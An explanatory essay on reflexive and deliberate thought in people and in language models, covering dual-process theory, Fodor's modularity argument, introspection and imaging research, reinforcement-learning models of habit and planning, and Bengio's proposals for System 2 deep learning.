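# Reflexive and deliberate thought in artificial systems: what is understood, and whether the gap matters for general AI

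## Fast and slow thinking in people and in machines

Psychologists have long distinguished two kinds of thinking. One, reflexive thought, is quick and automatic. A person who hears "2 + 2" has the answer before deciding to look for it. The other, deliberate thought, is slow and takes effort, as when the same person multiplies 17 by 24 without paper. Theories based on this distinction are called dual-process theories, and the two kinds have many other pairs of names, including intuition and reflection, System 1 and System 2, and Type 1 and Type 2.

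AI researchers borrowed the distinction between fast and slow thinking, at first mostly to describe what their systems lacked and more recently to describe their new abilities. Deliberate thought includes much of what psychologists call higher-order cognition, meaning reasoning, planning and controlling one's own thinking. General AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would have to do all of these in some way. Researchers disagree about whether current systems already deliberate and, if they don't, what would have to change.

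### The bat and the ball

One puzzle appears throughout this literature. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people first think of 10 cents, which is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.00 more, or $1.10, and the pair would cost $1.20 instead of $1.10. If x is the price of the ball in dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

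Shane Frederick included the puzzle in his 2005 Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that more than half of the students who tried the puzzle at Harvard, MIT and Princeton answered 10 cents, as did more than 80% at less selective universities. These students could do much harder algebra, and checking the answer takes a few seconds, so Kahneman attributes the error to a failure to check. Later research on the test found that many people start out with the correct answer, contrary to his assumption that 10 cents occurred first even to the people who got the puzzle right.

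### What separates the two kinds of thought

Kahneman's book made the names System 1 and System 2 famous, though he took them from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. In his account, System 1 runs automatically, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control, as when someone reads the words on a billboard or notices hostility in a voice. System 2 allocates attention to effortful mental work, such as filling out a tax form or checking a complicated argument. Effortful tasks interfere with each other, so it is unsafe to work out 17 × 24 while turning left into dense traffic.

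Kahneman told his readers that System 1 and System 2 are "fictitious characters" and that neither is located in any one part of the brain. On his account, "System 2 calculates products" describes mental arithmetic without explaining it. The sentence is shorthand for the observations that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort, suffers from distraction and is accompanied by dilated pupils. This description doesn't specify the components an engineer would need to build a System 2.

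Other researchers attached further properties to each kind of thought. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) lists the usual ones, roughly as follows.

| | Reflexive thought | Deliberate thought |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow |
| Capacity | High | Limited |
| Order of work | Many operations in parallel | One step after another |
| Awareness | Nonconscious | Conscious |
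| Control | Automatic | Controlled |
| Basis | Association | Rules |
| Content | Bound to a context | Abstract |
| Answers | Biased | Correct by the standards of logic or probability |
| Choices | From past experience | From likely consequences |
| Relation to cognitive ability | Independent | Correlated |

Some theorists add an evolutionary account, in which humans have an old mind that they share with other animals and a new mind that is distinctively human.

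The features in the table do not reliably occur together. A person can apply a rule without effort after enough practice, or reason explicitly but quickly. Critics have used such mismatches to argue against the whole two-system scheme. Evans and Stanovich concede the mismatches but answer that nearly every feature in the table is only a typical correlate, and they keep a much narrower definition.

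On that definition, reflexive (Type 1) processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears. It uses little working memory, the small store in which a mind holds and manipulates what it is thinking about. Deliberate (Type 2) processing relies heavily on working memory and supports hypothetical thinking, which requires keeping an imagined situation separate from beliefs about the real one. Stanovich calls this ability cognitive decoupling. In the bat-and-ball problem, a person who supposes that the ball costs 10 cents, works out that the total would be $1.20, and then drops the supposition has held a false price in mind without believing it.

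Evans and Stanovich also argue that reflexive processing supplies a default answer, which deliberate processing may or may not override. They expect deliberate processing to intervene when a problem is difficult or new and the person cares about the result, because working memory is too limited to use on everything. People who feel sure of a first answer also spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy. Other dual-process theorists, including Steven Sloman, propose that both kinds of processing run in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then always have to wait for the slow one to finish.

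Two rows of the table, speed and correctness, cause particular confusion in the literature on machines. By this definition, a fast answer need not be a reflexive one. Reflexive thought is also often right, especially where long practice has taught a person which cues to trust, and deliberate thought can introduce errors of its own. In a passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Dual Process Theory (System 1 & System 2)*, the writer Kaj Sotala argues that deliberation corrects errors through learned rules. A person can fix an intuitive error if a procedure for fixing it exists and the person has learned it. Slowing down does little to help someone who lacks that procedure, such as a person who cannot set up the equation.

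AI researchers have mostly kept the names System 1 and System 2, but Evans and Stanovich have given them up because the names suggest that the brain has exactly two systems. They think reflexive thought comes from a large and mixed set of processes, some innate and some learned through practice.

### How a language model answers

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, which developers train to predict text. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the input runs through the layers once, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of just "10 cents" takes only a few forward passes.

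A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers first got models to produce these steps by asking for them in the prompt. The steps affect the answer because every token a model writes becomes input to later passes. Once the model has written "2x = 0.10", a later pass can start from that line. The text then serves some of the functions that working memory serves for a person, although how far the similarity goes is disputed.

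A reasoning model answers this way because of its training, without being asked to. The training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule rewards the good ones (for instance, those that end in the correct answer), and the training procedure adjusts the network to make similar attempts more likely. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) describes reasoning models as separating "thinking" tokens from the tokens of the answer itself. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) uses a looser definition to settle a forecasting question. Under this definition, the model must have had significant training in using more than one forward pass before its final output, and the extra computation must leave some trace. That trace may be text or a list of activations, the numbers that a network computes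 internally during a pass, so a model could count as reasoning without writing its reasoning down.

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a single question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A longer chain of thought requires more forward passes, and therefore more inference-time compute. Many developers now let users set how much a model reasons, on a scale that can run from none to high.

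### Putting the two vocabularies together

Researchers usually apply the psychological terms to machines by calling a model's immediate answer System 1 and its worked-out answer System 2. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, one model replies "10 cents" at once. Another writes x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, reduces it to 2x = 0.10 and ends with 5 cents.

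*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating immediate responses and short chains of thought as intuition and long chains as deliberation. Its worked example is the same puzzle, with a chain that sets out a step-by-step approach, writes down the two equations and reaches 5 cents. The example is an illustration, not an experimental result, but it shows how little separates the two replies on this account, since the same network can produce both.

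In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested shopping agents based on six current models in a simulated grocery store. The agents ran with reasoning either switched off, to stand in for System 1, or set to high, to stand in for System 2. The researchers confirmed that the higher setting improved performance on a standard System 2 task. They call the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it concerns inputs and outputs and makes no claim about the computation in between. People also move between the two kinds of thought as a situation demands, whereas in the researchers' account a model's training and settings largely determine how much it reasons.

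The mapping is convenient, but researchers apply it differently. Some go by how much a model writes, others by which answer it gives. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), which goes by the answer, tests two models on 200 variants of each trick question at successive points in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. On the bat-and-ball problem, the smaller model mostly kept giving the intuitive answer, while the larger one, after enough training, switched between the intuitive answer and the correct one. The paper labels giving the intuitive answer System 1 thinking and giving the correct one System 2 thinking. Yet a model can also recall the correct answer if the puzzle was in its training text, much as a person who has seen the trick before can answer without doing any algebra.

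The amount of writing is also an unreliable sign of deliberate thought, because the written steps may only justify a reflexive answer. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a method in which a model proposes several possible next steps and a separate predictor scores them to decide which to pursue. One failure it discusses involves a written argument for the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem. The argument subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 because the bat costs $1.00 more, which leaves 10 cents for the ball. This reads well, so the predictor may score it highly, and the method may then never try the algebra.

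Evans and Stanovich distinguish the two types of thinking by whether the processing depends on working memory and whether it can handle a supposition without treating it as fact, neither of which can be determined from a final answer. They also distinguish types of processing from modes, which are styles of deliberate thought that range from quick and casual to slow and careful. Using a setting to make a model write more or less looks at least as much like a change of mode as a change of type.

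### Two meanings of "the gap"

Writers on AI who mention a gap between fast and slow thinking may have either of two comparisons in mind.

In one comparison, a researcher gives a single model the same questions twice, once allowing only a final answer and once allowing written steps. The second score minus the first, or the within-model gap, shows what the steps add, which depends on the task. Halimeh and colleagues found that more reasoning made their shopping agents less likely, on average, to go along with a preselected product, but more responsive to cues about what other people choose.

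Machines also need to be compared with people separately for each kind of thought. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) sums up a common view that language models have been good at fast responses and weak at complex reasoning, though some recent ones reason about as well as human experts in certain cases. Models also have weaknesses outside deliberate reasoning. The International AI Safety Report 2026, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that general-purpose models can excel in complex settings and still fail at tasks as simple as counting objects. Such findings go out of date quickly, but they make it hard to describe the difference between people and machines as a single gap.

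The two gaps can change independently. A model that answers 5 cents both with and without written steps has no within-model gap on the puzzle and does better than more than half of the Harvard, MIT and Princeton students in Kahneman's figures, but a model that fails both ways also has no within-model gap. Narrowing the difference between a model's quick answers and its worked ones therefore does not, by itself, show how close the model is to human ability or to general AI.

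The meaning of either gap depends on how reflexive and deliberate thought are related, and there are three main views. Some researchers think deliberate thought needs structure that ordinary language models lack, so more training and longer answers will not be enough to produce it. Others think it is reflexive thought run for longer, with each step using the result of the one before. A third group denies that thought divides into two systems, in machines or in people.

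## Why deliberate thought is poorly understood in people

Each of these views is a claim about what deliberate thought is, and psychologists have no worked-out theory of human deliberation that could decide between them. They know far more about perception and habit. Vision scientists can trace how cells early in the visual system respond to edges at particular angles, and a short equation predicts fairly well how quickly a rat will learn to press a lever for food. Nobody has a comparable account of how a student faced with the bat and the ball comes to think of calling the ball's price x. (Explaining an ability is a separate matter from building it. Engineers had programs that proved theorems decades before they had programs that could reliably recognize a cat, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.)

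### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered the best-known explanation of this imbalance in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He divided the mind into input systems, which handle perception and language, and central systems, which form beliefs and make plans. He argued that input systems are modules, which work quickly and automatically on a narrow range of material. Their most important feature is that they are informationally encapsulated, meaning that each module can use only its inputs and the information it stores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal even after a viewer has measured them and believes they are equal.

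A researcher who studies an encapsulated system can ignore nearly everything else about the person. To study the illusion, for example, a researcher only needs to vary the lines and arrowheads and ask people what they see. Their politics and weekend plans shouldn't affect the result.

In Fodor's view, forming a belief is different because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant. A light in the window is evidence that a neighbor is at home, but it becomes weaker evidence once the person remembers that the neighbor bought a timer last month, or that it is a school holiday. Fodor called this property isotropy. He also thought that belief formation is "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for a belief depends on the person's beliefs as a whole. A physicist who gets a strange reading can blame the instrument or the theory, and the better choice depends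 on how much the physicist's other beliefs would have to change in each case.

His argument then runs as follows:

1. Central systems form beliefs.
2. Belief formation is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An encapsulated system cannot do anything isotropic or Quinean, because it cannot reach enough of what the person knows.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. So central systems are not modules.

Fodor drew from this what he called the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science": the more global a mental process is, the less anyone understands it. He expected this to last for two reasons. First, if every central process can use all the available information, he didn't expect separate pieces of brain tissue to do separate parts of the work. Second, he thought that science advances by isolating simple parts that behave much the same alone as they do within the whole, and that a process that depends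 on everything has no such parts.

Fodor returned to the subject in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). A critical reply, *Yes, it does*, separates two problems in that book. The first concerns global properties, which a thought has because of the larger plan it belongs to. For example, the thought that the shop closes at five complicates a plan to buy milk after work but not a plan to buy it at noon. The second, the relevance problem, is how a mind finds the few facts that bear on a question without going through all the others.

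Critics have attacked the claim about perception too. When people watch a video of a mouth saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", they hear "da", so hearing speech uses vision. Listeners also fill in a missing sound to fit the rest of the sentence. If a cough replaces the first sound of "eel", they hear "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in one about an orange. Defenders of Fodor can treat speech perception as one module that takes in both sight and sound, but the effect of the sentence's meaning is harder for them to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes evidence that people's beliefs and desires change what they see, and a reply that much of this evidence concerns judgment or attention.

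The dispute about perception weakens Fodor's first law whichever side is right about the details. If perception draws on wider knowledge, then scientists have made great progress on a system that isn't encapsulated, so encapsulation can't be a requirement for progress. Fodor's case then rests on a difference of degree and on the relevance problem.

### What people can report about their own thinking

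*Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gave psychologists reasons to distrust an obvious way of studying reasoning, which is to ask people how they did it. In one study, 52 passersby in a store looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer asked directly.

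Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment that, unlike judging stockings, involved a reasoning problem. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in as many ways as they could. Most did not find the solution that interested him, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Maier then set one cord swinging as if by accident, and people typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the helpful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the other had helped.

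These results have limits. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they admit that they predicted the influences on people's responses no better than the people themselves did. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew what caused their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. A shopper might accurately report comparing the pairs and coming to prefer one without knowing that its position caused the preference.

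Newer evidence shows that people sometimes know a good deal about how they make choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two movies, that differed on nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated by fitting models to the choices. The average correlation for a participant was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. Around half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded. Participants also described their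 choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, so they probably weren't just inferring their preferences from their own behavior.

The same participants knew less about whether they had weighed everything up or used a shortcut. Their reports tracked the shortcuts that the models detected, but much more loosely than they tracked the weights. The study gave people the list of attributes, so it could not test whether they knew why some considerations came to mind and others didn't.

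People therefore seem to report the contents of working memory better than they report how those contents got there. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 can say that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408. Asked why they split 24 into 20 and 4, they may only be able to say that it seemed the natural thing to do. A theory of deliberate thought has to explain that choice as well as the sums. (Whether a language model's written steps can be trusted is a separate question with its own evidence.)

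### What brain imaging shows

If deliberate and reflexive thought used different parts of the brain, researchers could study each without relying on what people say. *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control* (Gronchi, Gavazzi and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier imaging studies to look for the areas involved. Its method, activation likelihood estimation, takes the locations of peak activity reported in each study, allows for some error in each location, and tests where they overlap more than chance would predict. The locations overlapped in several frontal areas, the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal part of the brain) and the insula (folded deep inside the brain).

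Tasks based on dual-process theory engage these areas, but the analysis didn't separate fast from slow thinking, so it can't show which areas belong to which. Gronchi and colleagues say that earlier attempts to find the neural basis of the distinction had mixed results, partly because standard imaging methods are difficult to use with the usual tasks. Imaging works best with many short, similar trials. The bat-and-ball puzzle works properly only once per person, takes some people five seconds and others a minute, and may involve both a reflexive answer and a deliberate check in the same trial.

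*Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) suggests that both kinds of thought may use the same circuits in different ways. The meta-analysis is consistent with this, but also with two networks that the pooled data couldn't distinguish.

Comparing intuitive and deliberate thought directly requires a task that people can do both ways. *Do intuitive and deliberate judgments rely on two distinct neural systems* describes a study in which one group judged faces intuitively and another deliberately. If the two kinds of judgment rely on separate systems, each group should show brain activity that the other lacks, whereas if they share one system, only the intuitive group should show extra activity, in areas linked to features of intuition such as nonconscious processing. For happy faces, the intuitive group showed more activity than the deliberate group in several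 areas, including visual areas at the back of the brain and areas just above the eyes. Both accounts predict extra activity in the intuitive group, so this half of the comparison can't decide between them.

### The problem of the inner agent

Theories of deliberate thought often include something that directs it. The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the most influential example in 1974. In their model, working memory has one store for speech sounds, another for visual and spatial material, and a "central executive" that directs attention and coordinates the two stores. Researchers soon learned a lot about the stores from experiments. For example, people remember lists of short words better than lists of long ones, which suggests that the speech store depends on silent rehearsal.

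The central executive was much harder to specify. It was supposed to decide what a person should attend to, but a theory that puts another decision-maker inside it doesn't explain how the deciding is done. Philosophers call this the homunculus problem, from the Latin for "little man". Baddeley acknowledged the problem and defended the executive as a temporary placeholder. In the 1990s he listed its supposed functions, such as dividing attention between two tasks and switching between strategies, so that researchers could explain them one at a time until there was no need for a homunculus.

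System 2 has the same weakness if we forget Kahneman's warning that it is a fictitious character. A better theory would explain what prompts a person to check an answer and how the result of the check changes what they do next.

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, show how a precise theory can still leave this part blank. In their economic model, the probability of choosing an option x is

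P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of w over all the options) + α × B(x)

where w is how attractive an option is to System 1, B(x) is 1 if x is the best option by the person's considered preferences and 0 otherwise, and α is the probability that System 2 makes the choice. Suppose that a sugary cereal has an attractiveness of 3 and a plain one has 1, but the shopper on reflection prefers the plain one. If α is 0.4, the shopper buys the plain cereal with probability 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4, or 0.55. The model makes testable predictions and fits some choice data better than several standard models. But in its basic form it simply assumes that System 2 examines every option and finds the best. Economists may need no more than that, but it doesn't explain deliberation.

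### Habit and planning

The best formal account of what each kind of thought might compute comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of learning from reward, which is also used to train reasoning models. In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan used this theory to explain when animals act from habit and when they plan.

Both methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. The habit system, which the field calls model-free, learns this number from experience. After each action it makes the update

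Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate η sets the size of each correction. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. If an action with a value of 0.5 brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the error is 0.5, and with η = 0.1 the value rises to 0.55. To choose by habit, the system picks the action with the highest stored value.

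The planning system, called model-based, calculates the value when it needs it:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. Together they make up the planner's model of the world. The sum runs over every situation that might follow. To find the values on the right, the planner applies the same equation to each later situation, so the calculation branches like a tree.

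An experiment from the early 1980s shows the difference in behavior. Researchers trained rats to press a lever for food, made the food repellent by pairing it with illness, and then returned the lever, which no longer delivered food. Moderately trained rats pressed much less, but rats with much more training kept pressing. A planner can lower R for the food and immediately recalculate the value of pressing. A habit's stored value doesn't record which reward produced it, so it stays high until pressing leads to a bad result.

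Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the more certain system controls each action. The habit system and the planning system each estimate how uncertain their values are, and the animal acts on the less uncertain value, so no inner agent has to choose between them. Early in training the habit system is very uncertain, because each experience corrects only one stored number, and the correction relies on other poorly learned numbers. The planning system makes better use of the same few experiences because it can combine them in its model. But each step of its calculation adds error that more practice doesn't remove, so with enough training the habit system becomes more certain and takes control. The same rule explains why actions close to the reward, such as going to the food tray, stay sensitive to the food's value for longer. Planning them takes fewer steps, which adds less error.

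Daw, Samuel Gershman and colleagues published the two-step task in 2011 to look for the same mixture in people. A participant first chooses between two symbols. One leads to a blue pair of symbols 70% of the time and a green pair the other 30%. The other symbol has these probabilities reversed. The participant then picks a symbol from the new pair, which pays money with a probability that drifts slowly over about 200 rounds.

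If the best blue symbol currently has a value of 0.4 and the best green one 0.6, and there is no discounting, a planner values the usually-blue symbol at 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and the usually-green one at 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Habit and planning lead to different choices after a round in which a participant picks the usually-blue symbol, lands on green instead, and wins. A person acting from habit repeats the first choice because it was followed by a win, whereas a planner switches to the other symbol because it is more likely to lead to green.

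On average, the participants did some of each. Brain imaging from the same experiment showed that signals in the striatum, a region associated with habit learning, reflected both kinds of value. In later work by Ross Otto and colleagues (2013), people planned less while doing a second demanding task, as the working-memory definition of deliberate thought would predict.

The evidence that people mix planning with habit is weaker than it first looked. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received more detailed instructions made choices that were almost entirely planned. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can appear to be mixing planning with habit. Some participants in earlier studies may therefore have been deliberating, but about a different task from the one the experimenters intended.

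Their result also points to a gap in the planning equation, which applies only once there is a list of actions, a measure of reward and a model of what leads to what. Participants in the two-step task get all three, as symbols to choose from, money and a rough explanation of how the game works. Someone deciding whether to change careers has to think up the alternatives, work out what they want and judge which facts matter. In the bat-and-ball problem, one possible action is to call the ball's price x, but only a person who thinks of that step can take it. The equation describes how to evaluate the step once it is on the list, but not how a person comes to think of it, which is the subject of Fodor's relevance problem.

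### Replies to Fodor

Murphy (2019), in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science*, argues that research has refuted Fodor's prediction. He accepts that central processes may be messier than perception, but he thinks Fodor never gave a clear argument that they can't be studied, and he points to large advances on topics such as decision making and analogy. For example, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) describes mathematically how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory of analogy explains why people comparing an atom to the solar system focus on what revolves around what and ignore the fact that the sun is hot.

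This refutes the claim that central processes cannot be studied scientifically at all, but it does less to answer the relevance problem. In experiments on decision making, researchers usually tell people what the gambles are, and in many experiments on analogy they present both things to be compared, so they have already picked out what is relevant.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that central systems are modules in a looser sense than Fodor's. His modules can use outside information, though never all of it. One of his arguments is that the mind is a computer with limited time and energy, so each of its parts must have access to only some of what the person knows. Richard Samuels replied that a system can have access to everything without consulting everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Carruthers does not refute Fodor's original argument, because he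 has changed what "module" means. Samuels's point does more to weaken Fodor's pessimism, because it means an open system could still be practical to run if it had a good way of choosing what to look up, and finding one is an ordinary research problem.

Researchers have made the most progress on the inner agent by building computational models of executive control. Many of these models simulate the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the ink color of a word, such as GREEN printed in red. Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland built a neural network for it in 1990, with one pathway for reading words and another for naming colors. The reading pathway was stronger because the network had practiced reading more. A separate unit represented the instruction "name the color" and sent extra activity into the color pathway, so the network named the color instead of reading the word.

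That did not explain what adjusts the strength of the instruction. In 2001, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the brain measures conflict between responses, which in the simplest case is proportional to the product of their activity levels. If "red" is active at 0.9 and "green" at 0.1, the product is 0.09, and if both are at 0.5, it is 0.25. In their model, high conflict on one trial strengthens the instruction unit for the next. This reproduces people's tendency to be more careful just after a difficult trial, using only a multiplication and a feedback connection.

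Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank went further in 2006 with a model that learns what to hold in working memory. Its gates either let new information into a memory store or protect what is already there. They learn from a reward signal much like the prediction error in the habit equation. A system can therefore learn to control its own memory in roughly the way a rat learns to press a lever.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi also claim to avoid the regress, but with less detail. In their theory, reflexive thought adjusts neural activity to satisfy a set of equations, and deliberate thought changes which equations apply. The mechanism that selects the equations "plays the role of the 'I.'" They assume the network of equations without explaining how it forms, so the theory still relies heavily on the "I." The gating model specifies how its controller learns, although O'Reilly and Frank still had to choose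 the task, the stimuli and the reward.

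## The view that deliberation needs new structure

Some AI researchers think that neural networks lack much of what the planning equation requires, such as a model of what leads to what. In their view, a larger network with more training data has better reflexes, but deliberate thought also needs a separate component or a built-in assumption about how the world is organized, and they disagree about what to add.

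### Bengio's current and future deep learning

The best-known statement of this view is a December 2019 lecture by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning (DL), the training of neural networks with many layers. The lecture, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), labeled System 1 "current DL" and System 2 "future DL". Bengio thought bigger datasets, bigger models and faster computers would not be enough to get from one to the other, because networks needed far more examples than people do and made stupid errors when conditions changed. As an example of how much training networks needed, TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) cites OpenAI's networks for the video game Dota, which played for the equivalent of 45,000 years before they beat the world champions.

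Bengio's main example was driving. A driver on a familiar route can chat with a passenger and hardly think about the road, but in a strange city has to read the signs and concentrate. People deliberate in situations that practice has not prepared them for, and networks did badly in such situations. Researchers use the term out-of-distribution generalization for good performance on problems that differ in kind from those seen in training. Bengio took the networks' failures at this as a sign that they lacked deliberate thought.

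Bengio wanted neural networks to learn to do what engineers' hand-written rules had done in symbolic AI, while relying on good reflexes for most of the processing. He did not want to return to symbolic AI itself, which handled uncertainty badly and searched slowly because it had no trained intuition about where to look.

### Assumptions that could help a network deliberate

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, propose adding more inductive biases to deep learning. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that favors some solutions over others. Every learning system needs some because many solutions fit the same training examples but give different results on other inputs. Image networks, for example, are often designed to treat a cat the same way wherever it appears in the picture, so they don't have to learn about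 cats separately for each position. Goyal and Bengio argue that human deliberation depends on further biases, and that data and computing power are "important but insufficient" without them.

One of these biases is toward reasoning about things people can name, such as a ball or a price, which Goyal and Bengio suggest are usually also the things that cause events and are affected by them. A learner with this bias would describe a video in terms of objects acting on each other instead of pixels changing color. It would also prefer causes to trends, because trends can fail when conditions change. For example, a rule that a country's output grows 5% a year works only until the economy changes, while the law relating mass to energy still holds.

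Another is that dependencies are sparse, so each fact depends directly on only a few others. "If I drop the ball, it will fall" is a strong prediction from very little information, whereas nobody can predict one pixel of a photograph from three others. Goyal and Bengio connect this sparsity to the small size of working memory. A mind that can hold only a few items can still reason well if each step needs only a few, and the limit may even lead it to describe the world in terms of sparse dependencies. They draw on global workspace theory, in which specialized processes in the brain compete to put information into a small shared store that broadcasts it to all the others. They would therefore build into machines the same bottleneck that Evans and Stanovich use to define deliberate thought.

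Knowledge should also come in reusable modules. For example, "if John is hungry, he looks for food" becomes reusable when it is restated as a rule about any person. A network that predicts how balls move around a box could apply the same module to each ball and consider two balls together only when they collide. A system can combine such modules in ways that never occurred in training. In his lecture, Bengio gave the example of someone who escapes from a car by breaking the window with a headrest.

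Goyal and Bengio also assume that interventions make local changes. An action happens at one place and time, so it directly affects only a few things, however large the consequences. Locking two doors in a maze may completely change the best way out, but a person can describe the change in a sentence. A learner with this bias would look for the one or two things that had changed and keep the rest of its knowledge.

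The last main proposal is that the causal chains worth thinking about are short. A driver who finds a flat tire in the evening may think of the broken glass on the road that morning and skip everything in between. Some networks process a sequence one step at a time, and during training a correction has to pass back through every step, usually weakening on the way. A direct link between the morning and the evening avoids most of that loss.

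Language models already had part of this. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets the computation for each token draw on whichever earlier tokens seem relevant. Goyal and Bengio credited attention with letting a network apply the same operation to different objects, much as a program applies a function to different variables. They thought attention still lacked a way to make firm choices, since it blends its options together, and a way to reason about which pieces of knowledge to combine. They offered no complete design and described how to fit all the biases into one system as an open question.

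### Why a causal model recovers faster

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, worked out what a learner gains from modelling cause and effect in the right direction. In their example, rain causes people to open umbrellas. A causal model stores the probability of rain and the probability of an open umbrella given the weather, while a reversed model stores the probability of an open umbrella and the probability of rain given whether umbrellas are open. Both models can fit data from one place perfectly.

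Suppose it rains 20% of the time in one town, where people have their umbrellas open 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it is dry. Both models are then used in a second town, where people have the same umbrella habits but it rains 60% of the time.

| Model | Stored probability | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Causal | Umbrella, if raining | 0.90 | 0.90 |
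| Causal | Umbrella, if dry | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reversed | Umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Reversed | Rain, if umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Reversed | Rain, if no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The causal model has to relearn one number, while the reversed model has to relearn all three. If each variable can take N values instead of two, the causal model has to relearn N − 1 numbers and the reversed model N² − 1, which is 9 and 99 when N is ten.

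The difference is greater when someone breaks the correlation altogether. If a film crew in the first town has everyone on the street open an umbrella, the reversed model still gives rain a probability of 0.69. A causal model that includes the crew's action sets both umbrella probabilities to 1 and correctly leaves the probability of rain at 0.20.

Bengio and his coauthors tested the first kind of change in 10,000 simulated runs, with ten values per variable. The causal model adapted faster, and most of its advantage came in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough examples from the new setting, the two models performed equally well.

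A learner can also use this difference to find out which way the causation runs. It starts with a probability p that the causal model is the right one, lets both models adapt to a few examples from the new setting, and then adjusts p to reduce

R = −log [ p × L(causal) + (1 − p) × L(reversed) ]

where each L is the probability that the model gave to the new examples as it adapted. R falls when p moves toward the model that predicted better, so after many changes of setting p should approach 1.

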